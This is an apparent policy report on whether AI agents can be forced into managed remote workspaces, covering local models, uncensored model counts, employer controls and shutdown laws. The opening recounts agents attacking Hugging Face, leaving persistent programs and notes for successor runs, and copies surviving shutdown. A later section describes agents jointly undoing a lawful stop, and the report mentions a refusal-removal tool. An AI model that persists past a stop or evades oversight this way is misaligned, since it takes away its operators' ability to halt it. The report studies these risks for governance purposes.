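Copies are harder to stop because the administrator may not know they exist. OpenAI took several days to shut everything down, even with staff from across the company involved. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down all work using that family of research models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack, along with models derived from it. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. It is now building tools to stop tests across the company by type of agent or task.

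The agents had also left programs running on Hugging Face's servers. Turning off every machine OpenAI owned would not have removed these programs, so Hugging Face had to rebuild its servers.

Simple time limits seem to have helped more than any emergency measure at OpenAI. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because these runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little of use. The limits did not depend on anyone at OpenAI noticing the activity. NVIDIA's delegation records include a time limit for each task, and employers could also set one for agents on laptops. Time limits are less effective if agents can leave notes for their successors, as the agents at OpenAI did.

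### When agents run the controls

Companies increasingly use agents to operate data centres, including the systems that allocate computing power and manage logins. Such an agent might restart a service that an administrator had just stopped, because its job is to keep services running. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, worked through a model of five such agents by hand and found that no single agent could undo a lawful stop from the normal starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents could.

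The paper identifies a gap in the usual company practice of approving agents one at a time. An agent that can create a spare copy of a program may be safe on its own, and so may one that restarts important programs after a failure, but together they can bring back a program that somebody has deliberately stopped. The paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

A company can make a stop apply to later copies of a program and prevent agents from lifting it. It also needs at least one way to stop the system that doesn't depend on any agent, with its own login and a person who knows how to use it. NVIDIA's design has no defence against an attacker who controls the system that manages the virtual machines, and a company that puts agents in charge of that system gives them that control from the start.

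## How much agent work can move to models on local hardware

A bookkeeper who installs an agent at home to avoid the employer's workspace can use a hosted model or run one on their own computer. The provider can cut off the agent's access to a hosted model, but no outside company can cut off a local one. How much agent work would escape a society-wide rule therefore depends largely on how much people can do with models they run themselves.

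### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all the model's parameters in memory. Their size in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the number of bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers release many models at 16 bits per parameter, and users often compress them to 4 bits, a process called quantization. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, notes that quantization can make a model less accurate but usually leaves it good enough for practical use.

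At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 15 GB, and one with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB. The table adds a small model and two large open-weight models from July 2026, whose sizes come from the investor Tunguz (2026). The last two columns show how many chips it would take to hold the parameters alone. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory, and its H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 GB.

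| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | RTX 5090 cards | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB | 1 | 1 |
| A mid-sized model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Inkling, from Thinking Machines | 975 billion | 488 GB | 16 | 7 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 | 7 |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 | 18 |

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500. Sixteen would have cost up to $40,000, plus the computers to hold them. They would also need far more power than a wall socket supplies. Prices may well have risen since. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, and expected this to push advanced AI further towards big cloud providers. For comparison, Microsoft's new laptop with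 an NVIDIA chip costs $2,599. A machine for a 30-billion-parameter model probably still costs a few thousand dollars, which a keen hobbyist or a small firm can afford. A trillion-parameter model is more realistic for a larger company or an organised criminal group.

The computer also needs working space, mainly for intermediate results kept for all the text the model has read. For Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from 2025, these take about a quarter of a megabyte per token (a word or part of a word). Forty invoices and the emails around them might come to 50,000 tokens and add about 13 GB. The model and its working space would just fit on the gaming card. An agent that worked all day would run out of room unless its loop regularly shortened the record.

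Speed is another limit. A computer running an ordinary model has to read every parameter from memory for each token it produces. An RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 GB a second, so it could run a 15 GB model at roughly 120 tokens a second for a single agent. A desktop PC's main memory is around twenty times slower, which would give about 6 tokens a second. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens a day, or an average of 58 a second. The RTX 5090 could keep up with that agent. The desktop couldn't, but it might be fast enough to sort a bookkeeper's invoices overnight. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them much faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need.

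### How far behind models on one machine are

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that anyone with one RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, with about 30 billion parameters, came out in July 2025 and scored 53 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 nearly eight months earlier. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a week after the Qwen model, scored 69.

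That estimate is more than a year old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, had no newer one for consumer hardware in late November 2026. The estimate also relies largely on exam-style questions and people's ratings of chat answers. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

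The engineer who talked about memory prices had a much lower opinion of local models, saying that on hardware costing less than $5,000 they are "really not that smart" and their reasoning is "extremely limited". This is one person's judgement, though other interviewees were also sceptical about consumer hardware. According to the interview evidence, frontier models, the most capable available, need at least eight to sixteen GPUs. That fits the table above, since a trillion-parameter model's weights fill seven H100s before counting working memory.

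The engineer and Epoch AI could both be right, because a model can match the best of a year ago and still look weak next to today's. If the 6-to-12-month lag still holds, a model running on a gaming card in December 2026 can match the best models from between December 2025 and June 2026, at least on this kind of test. That may be enough for many office tasks. The bookkeeper's agent doesn't need a model that can prove theorems to copy amounts from invoices into a spreadsheet, and OpenClaw's first users were already using the hosted models of late 2025 to check inboxes and arrange calendars.

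### The best open-weight models, which need servers

Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. The table lists estimates of their lag from Epoch AI, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

| Published | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
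| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| June 2026 | An index that includes some agent tasks (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks (AISI) | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

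These lags measure time, and even a short one can correspond to a large difference in ability. For each open model, Yaroslavvb measured how long before its release a closed model had first reached the same score. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after a closed model had first reached that score, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. Similarly, the four-month lag in Epoch AI's May estimate corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

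The lag is also not clearly shrinking. AISI measured 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, but Epoch AI found 6 to 7 months in October using different tests.

### Why long tasks are harder

AISI's tests are the most useful for judging agents because they include both short and long tasks. The short tasks tested single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program, on 70 problems with five attempts each. The main long task, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

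DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On the longer test, The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber tasks. Anyone judging it by the short tasks alone would have overestimated it as an agent. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the newer Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5.

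AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it didn't know how to attack the next computer or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so real attacks would often be harder. AISI also did little to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than its results suggest.

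Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 82% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 13%. Real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, so the true difference is usually smaller. Still, this compounding helps explain how a model can nearly match frontier models in chat but fall well behind them on tasks that take an hour.

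AISI didn't test any models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. A 30-billion-parameter model would probably fall further behind on long tasks than GLM-5.2 did, so the 6-to-12-month lag that Epoch AI measured is likely a minimum for agents.

### Why most people would still use a hosted model

Saving money is a weak reason to run a model at home. According to Bollinger and colleagues, a very active agent using 5 million tokens a day would cost about $75 a day at 2026 prices. If a local model could do the same work, a $2,500 card would pay for itself in about five weeks, excluding electricity. But few people's agents are that busy, and hosted open-weight models can be very cheap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated an average cost of $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5.

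People who run models themselves are therefore more likely to want privacy, offline use or freedom from someone else's rules. A law that required all agents to run in managed workspaces would give more people a reason to want that freedom. Some would buy hardware and others would rent a server abroad, where they could run a much larger model than they could at home.

### What the counts of local models can tell us

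Nobody knows how many people run models on their own machines. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) says that developers can't see what people ask a model that runs locally. It reports anecdotes instead, including accounts of people making pornography with altered models and a claim by someone in a pro-ISIS chat room to have used one to research a bombing.

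The 8,608 repositories of modified models mentioned earlier come from Sokhansanj's study of the Hugging Face website. In his tests of 20 such models, some with 14 billion parameters complied with unsafe requests as readily as some with 70 billion. He also cites a team that removed most of the safety protections from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for less than $200. However, a small model that agrees to run a fraud may not be capable of doing it well.

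The 43 million downloads of these models are a poor measure of how many people use them. Hugging Face counts downloads by repository and doesn't publish how many people made them. Someone who runs a model on a rented server may download it again every time the server starts, and copies passed between friends aren't counted. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", which would bring in models that people use for fiction.

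10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is a newer and broader count, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models and 8,164 held compressed copies, mostly in formats that suit ordinary computers. A language model sorted the repositories, so some are probably in the wrong category. The two studies searched the same website with overlapping terms, so adding their totals would count many models twice.

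The copies make these models very hard to withdraw. On average, other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times, and three accounts had produced 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs notes that copies remain under other accounts and on other sites. Modified models have also become easier to make. Heretic, a tool released in late 2025, removes a model's refusals with a single command, and the number of new modified models rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

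Most of this still falls short of capable agents. The most common model size was 3 to 8 billion parameters, at 41% of the repositories. A model that size needs 1.5 to 4 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter and runs on an ordinary laptop, but is probably too weak for long tasks. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used modified models. It classed 411 as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. The largest group, 37%, were chatbots. The programs had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, which suggests that most have few users.

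*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) scanned the internet and found 320,102 publicly reachable services running language models. A model on a home computer behind a normal router wouldn't appear in the scan, so the number of local models could be far higher. But some of the services found may belong to companies or universities, and the total doesn't show how many run agents. Still, the scan shows that running one's own model was already common in 2025 and that many people did it carelessly.

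### Attackers who use open models

The clearest evidence that harmful agent work already happens outside managed environments comes from the NCSC, the UK's cybersecurity agency. In November 2026 it reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using agent software that security testers built to probe their clients' defences. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to the spread of that software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

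The resellers offer access to hosted models, so a provider that finds the accounts they use can close those accounts. Nobody can cut off access to an open model that an attacker has already downloaded. The NCSC doesn't say how many attackers use hosted models and how many use open ones, or whether they run the open models at home or on rented servers. The attacks are therefore good evidence of what open-weight models can do in general, but weaker evidence of what they can do on a gaming card.

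So far the agents have mostly made old methods faster. The NCSC found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness and made so much noise that they were easy to detect. It thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, but warned that future tools may be stealthier.

Some evidence suggests that open models can also do more skilled work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. The model did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had reported in July that underground markets were selling custom models and models with their safeguards bypassed.

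### What a central rule would miss today

A central rule would miss some of the short, routine work that people can do with a 30-billion-parameter model, such as sorting files, drafting replies or pulling figures out of invoices. An employee with a good gaming PC could do all of this at home without a provider. The main danger for an employer is that client data ends up on that PC, a risk the employer can reduce by controlling who can download the data. Most staff probably won't set up a local model while hosted models are better and easier to use.

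Longer work, such as building a large program or breaking into a company's network step by step, currently needs a bigger model. Companies, criminal groups and governments can buy the servers to run one, and individuals can rent them. A rule about users' devices would not cover this work either, though a cloud company would know who was paying for rented servers. Only tasks that need the best closed models are hard to do outside a provider's control, and an attacker may be able to buy stolen access to those models.

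So the people most likely to escape a rule that applies to everyone are hobbyists, who mostly do little harm, and determined attackers, who do a lot. A low-skilled fraudster falls between these groups. They could use a small modified model to write convincing scam messages, but would probably struggle to set up an agent that runs the whole scam on its own.

### How a constant lag changes this each year

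Even if the lag stays the same, the amount of work outside the rule grows every year because models keep improving. Suppose a gaming card can always run a model as good as the best closed models of 12 months earlier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so a hobbyist could run a comparable model at home by June 2027. Nobody could withdraw that copy the way Anthropic withdrew the hosted model. A central rule would have controlled work at that level for about a year, and by then newer closed models would be doing harder work than the hobbyist's model could.

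If local models trail by two years on long agent tasks, the rule would control the use of each new level of ability for two years. Whatever the lag, the rule delays uncontrolled use but doesn't prevent it. The delay could still be valuable. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. For example, a bank could use a new model to find and fix flaws in its payment system before criminals have a model as good.

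Costs also fall during the delay. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. A long simulated attack of the kind AISI ran cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, an attack of the same quality would cost $9 to $17 a year later and about $1 to $3 the year after that, when the budget for ten attempts today would cover hundreds.

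The lag could also change. Higher memory prices would slow the spread of local models, and the largest open-weight models have become too big for any home computer. Developers could stop publishing their best models' parameters. But better compression and training could fit more ability into 15 GB, and AISI calls the future of the gap uncertain. A government considering a rule for everyone should therefore arrange yearly tests of the best models that run on a $3,000 computer, using long agent tasks instead of exam questions. These tests would directly estimate how long the rule could keep each new ability under control.

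## Who could require remote execution, and how far it could be enforced

An employer could require its staff to run agents only in managed remote workspaces, a vendor could require the same of its customers, and a government could require it of everyone. The employer has the most control over the machines, but only those it owns.

### Four employer controls, and the home computer

Employers usually start with device management, software that lets an administrator list the programs on a machine, change its settings and remove things remotely. On a company laptop, the administrator could find OpenClaw and delete it. The owner of a personal computer has to enroll it first, and on personal phones device management often covers only a separate work area. The bookkeeper's home computer is normally not enrolled.

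An application allowlist lets only approved programs start. It suits a bookkeeper, who needs perhaps a dozen programs, but programmers need general tools such as Python and Node.js, which run whatever code the user gives them. OpenClaw, for example, runs on Node.js. Because an agent loop can be a few dozen lines long, an employer that approves Python in effect approves any agent written in it.

Employers can block network connections to particular addresses and use the same traffic to find agents. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* explains that the company's security software, which must be installed on the laptop, detects when the laptop looks up openclaw.ai and can show which outside models the agent may be using. A phone on a mobile connection bypasses the office network, and so does an agent on a rented server that takes instructions through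 WhatsApp.

Of the four controls, access conditions are the most worth paying for. They work differently because the employer doesn't have to find the agent. The accounting system checks each login and accepts it only from a managed device or from the workspace. A home computer fails the check whether or not it has an agent on it.

It still leaves gaps. The bookkeeper can email a client list home. If the employer lets staff open the workspace from their own computers, an agent on the bookkeeper's home computer that can read the screen and type could do the bookkeeper's work in the workspace. The accounting system would record an ordinary session by a logged-in employee. The employer could prevent this by accepting only managed laptops, but staff could then no longer work from any device, which is one of the attractions of a remote workspace.

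### How many staff use unapproved AI

Surveys suggest that a ban alone would leave many people still using the banned tools. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries for their 2024 Work Trend Index, and 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. That year, the software company Software AG surveyed 6,000 office workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Half used AI tools that their employer hadn't provided, and 46% said they would keep using them even if their employer banned them.

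All of these sponsors sell products to employers, and Microsoft sells an approved alternative to the tools its survey counted. Both surveys predate OpenClaw and asked about AI tools in general, which in 2024 mostly meant chatbots. Pasting a letter into a chatbot takes much less effort than installing an agent and connecting it to a mailbox, so the share of staff who run unapproved agents is probably far lower. The 46% is also self-reported, by people who were not facing discipline when they answered.

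### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

The largest reported attempt to keep a local agent off work computers came in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing copies to their superiors for checks and possible removal. The ban also covered some employees' personal phones if they used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

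The reports rest on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). The official warnings from the same period are better documented. *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and that the central bank separately warned the financial sector about AI.

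Outside state offices, policy encouraged OpenClaw. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* describes city governments offering free computing credits and cash rewards to OpenClaw ventures, while hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters to have engineers install the agent. In mid-March, days after the notices, the security firm SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active installations in China and 48,900 in the United States. Those counts don't separate installations in state banks from those in homes, so they can't show whether the notices worked, and nobody seems to have published compliance figures.

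China's central government controls its internet more than most governments do, but in these notices it acted as an employer and a bank supervisor. It did not forbid people from running the agent at home.

Evidence about private firms is thinner. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, said that staff at some American companies might be fired for using it, while at many Chinese companies "you might get fired if you don't use OpenClaw". He has an obvious stake in the subject and gave no numbers.

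### What scans of exposed installations count

Several security companies have scanned the internet for OpenClaw installations. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 that anyone could reach on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Daily scans by Bitsight found more than 30,000 distinct installations between 27 January and 8 February, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard then found 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

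The first two totals measure different things. Censys counted the installations online at one moment, while Bitsight counted every installation that appeared during a 13-day period, even if the owner then took it down.

*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify agents, repeats another source's much higher figure of more than 500,000 exposed installations in late March. Earlier that month, SecurityScorecard counted about 134,000 in China and the United States combined, the two largest users in Censys's scan, so the higher figure needs better support before anyone relies on it.

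Censys found that most exposed OpenClaw installations required a token for access. But OpenClaw accepted very weak tokens, and Cruz got in with the single letter "a". He also quotes researchers who put a decoy installation online and saw the first probes within minutes. Some of the attackers ignored the language model and attacked OpenClaw's Gateway directly.

None of these scans can measure how many people run OpenClaw on a laptop, because by default it accepts connections only from the machine it is on, so a copy installed as intended doesn't appear. The copies that do appear are mostly not on laptops. Cruz found that rented cloud servers were the most common arrangement, partly because online influencers recommended them. Censys traced at least 30% of the copies it found to Alibaba's cloud, though it warned that its scanning may over-represent that provider.

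Many of these agents already ran remotely, on cheap servers that hobbyists had set up in an evening and left unmonitored, sometimes with almost no password protection. They would satisfy a rule that only required agents to run somewhere other than the user's device, yet many would have been safer on a laptop. So a government would have to define who counts as a competent workspace operator, and then inspect the operators.

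### What a vendor could insist on

A model provider could stop selling direct access to its strongest model and offer the model only through an agent that runs on the provider's servers. The bookkeeper would give that agent a task and get back a spreadsheet, but could not connect a different agent loop to the model.

Vendors have taken smaller steps in this direction. Anthropic has removed local execution for new Cowork tasks on some plans. It also announced that Claude Code subscribers would have to pay extra to use their subscriptions with OpenClaw. The company cited engineering constraints, but the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the charge made the open-source tool less convenient while Anthropic was improving its own. Convenience may move more people to remote agents than any prohibition would. Tencent, for example, lets users control its agents from inside WeChat, where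 many of them already spend much of the day.

A provider that sells direct access to its model can't easily tell where a customer's agent loop is running, because a laptop and a data centre can send exactly the same text. The provider could accept requests only from approved workspaces and require cryptographic proof from each workspace's hardware of what it is running. A customer could still put a small relay program in an approved workspace and send requests through it from home, unless the workspace's controls blocked the relay.

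Hosted-only access would be harder to get around, but a local program could still type tasks into the hosted agent's web page and act on the answers. The provider could forbid this in its terms and close accounts that appear to be automated, which would catch some of these programs.

Competition is a bigger obstacle. OpenClaw's users have a financial reason to switch providers, since an agent's task can use five to thirty times as many tokens as a chat. The Council cites estimates that Chinese models cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones. It also says the world's six most-used models in early April, measured in tokens, were all Chinese. If a single American company closed off direct access, it would probably lose customers to these models, and an agreement among all the leading companies to do so might draw scrutiny from competition authorities.

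Some customers also want their own machine. The online shop Tmall reported that computer sales rose 40% in March, as people in China bought dedicated machines for their agents.

Business customers would object for a different reason. An employer with a workspace like NVIDIA's couldn't use the vendor's best model there and would have to rely on the vendor's logs. A vendor's rule would put more agents in remote environments, but it would also take many of them away from the employer, the overseer NVIDIA had in mind.

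### What existing laws require

Perez, whose study of AI incidents found that people rarely stop harmful systems, also surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system or service.

| Instrument | Main stopping requirement |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems need a stop function, and their users must suspend them if they present a risk |
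| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers must respond to serious incidents, and authorities can require a suspension or recall |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop producing illegal content, and regulators can order a service suspended |
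| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service if they discover a major security threat |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI content |

Only the EU law, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system while it is operating. No instrument in force that Perez examined covers the servers on which an agent's program runs, let alone requires them to be remote, and none applies to the websites that distribute open-weight models.

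The older Korean law comes closest to covering an agent run at home, because an agency can request a shutdown from a user as well as from a developer or provider. The user must comply unless there is good cause not to. However, someone would first have to find out that the agent existed and whose it was. Perez also doubts that the law could work in an emergency, because it spreads the power across the whole central government.

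The EU law formally has the broadest reach. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that it applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and to systems whose output people use there. But most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the courts. Many agents don't qualify, and the bookkeeper's agent probably wouldn't either. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The paper adds that governments already struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to oversee agents.

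Thresholds based on computing power don't provide a basis for requiring remote execution. Ansari compared the main ones and found that each depends on the computing power used to train a model. None creates a duty that depends on how or where people later run the model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, doesn't mention where AI systems run. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others through a programming interface or hosted service, if the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned the company and its affiliates at least $500 million in the previous year.

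Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Qualifying incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, concealing its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer didn't intend. A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

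An order would affect agents both on laptops and in workspaces, but not those using local models, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The bill exempts anyone who operates a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. It lets the company appeal to the Secretary within 48 hours and later to a federal court, but creates no such route for users who lose access.

Perez notes that the bill went to a House subcommittee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Lawmakers could reintroduce it and add a requirement about where agents run. Perez's proposals don't depend on such a requirement. He would impose a duty to maintain a way of stopping an agent at each site where somebody can halt it, and give public authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on.

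### What inspecting private computers would take

A government that required remote execution could check data centres and large employers much as it checks them for other purposes. To find agents on private computers, it would need either software on each machine or a reason to search particular ones.

China tried the first approach for a different purpose. In 2009 it told manufacturers to include a filtering program called Green Dam with every new PC, mainly to block pornography. Researchers at the University of Michigan soon found flaws that would let a website take control of any computer running the program. After objections from users, manufacturers and foreign governments, China postponed the requirement the day before it was due to begin, and later dropped it for home computers.

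A program that looks for agents would need deeper access than a web filter because it would have to see what other programs were doing, and that access would make it a very attractive target for attackers. It would also flag some computers by mistake. If a country had 100 million home computers and the program wrongly flagged one in a thousand, officials would have to deal with 100,000 innocent households. If the program relied on spotting connections to AI services, it would miss agents that run entirely on the user's computer.

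Searching only suspects' machines is more practical and much less intrusive. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search even the phone of someone they have arrested. With a warrant, investigators could look for an illegal agent after a fraud. Prosecutors would then use the rule mainly to add a charge against people caught for something else. That has some deterrent value, but nobody could watch or stop the agent before the crime.

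Controls could also be built into hardware. Perez cites proposals for advanced chips that stop working unless their owner regularly renews a licence. A regulator might use licences to control who has such chips, but couldn't tell from a licence alone whether a chip was running an agent or a video game. The many gaming cards already in people's homes have no such mechanism.

### Agents and models from abroad

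A country that banned local agents would also have to deal with suppliers outside its borders. An Austrian programmer created OpenClaw, many of its users prefer Chinese models, and copies of both are on websites around the world. The government could order domestic companies to remove their copies and could block some foreign sites, but a model small enough for a gaming PC fits on a cheap USB stick. Once one copy is in the country, people can pass it on without the internet.

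Rented servers abroad are slightly easier to control, because somebody has to pay for them. Two governments could agree to make their cloud companies check customers, as American export rules already require in some cases, and to answer each other's requests for records. The agreement would do little about servers in a country that didn't join. Foreign suppliers that want to do business openly have more to lose, so the EU can hope to influence a large American company but not an anonymous person who uploads a modified model.

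A government would therefore find it easiest to enforce a requirement on organisations it already supervises. It could require remote workspaces for its own departments, then for contractors handling sensitive data, and perhaps for banks. It could inspect the records of all three, and it could end a contractor's contract or revoke a bank's licence for not complying.

### What partial compliance would achieve

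Suppose a rule moves a share *c* of all agent work into managed workspaces. Let *m* be the risk from each unit of work inside them and *u* the risk from each unit outside. Then:

total risk = c × m + (1 − c) × u

If work outside the workspaces has a risk of 1, the total risk is also 1 before any work moves. If 90% of the work moves and workspaces cut its risk by 80%, then c is 0.9, m is 0.2, and the total is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.28. If the work left outside is twice as risky, the total is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.38.

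These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *m*, and a single breach of a large operator could raise it for everyone at once. The formula still helps compare accidents with deliberate misuse. The table also includes a case in which only half the work moves, and one in which the tenth of the work that stays outside accounted for 80% of all deliberate harm.

| Case | Risk before | Inside | Outside | Risk after |
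|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% moves; all work equally risky | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 90% moves; the rest was always twice as risky | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 50% moves; all work equally risky | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 90% moves; the rest causes 80% of the harm | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Accidents are likely to resemble the first three rows. A bookkeeper doesn't know in advance that their agent will misread an invoice, so they have no reason to avoid the workspace on that account. If most of the work moves to the workspace, most of the accidents should therefore happen there too. Even an employer that persuades only half its staff to use it gets a worthwhile reduction in accidents on users' devices.

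Deliberate misuse is closer to the last row, because fraudsters have good reason to stay out of managed workspaces. In that row, the rule would move 90% of the work into workspaces but prevent only 16% of the harm. If better workspaces cut the risk inside them by 90% instead of 80%, the total in the last row would fall only from 0.84 to 0.82, compared with a fall from 0.28 to 0.19 in the first row.
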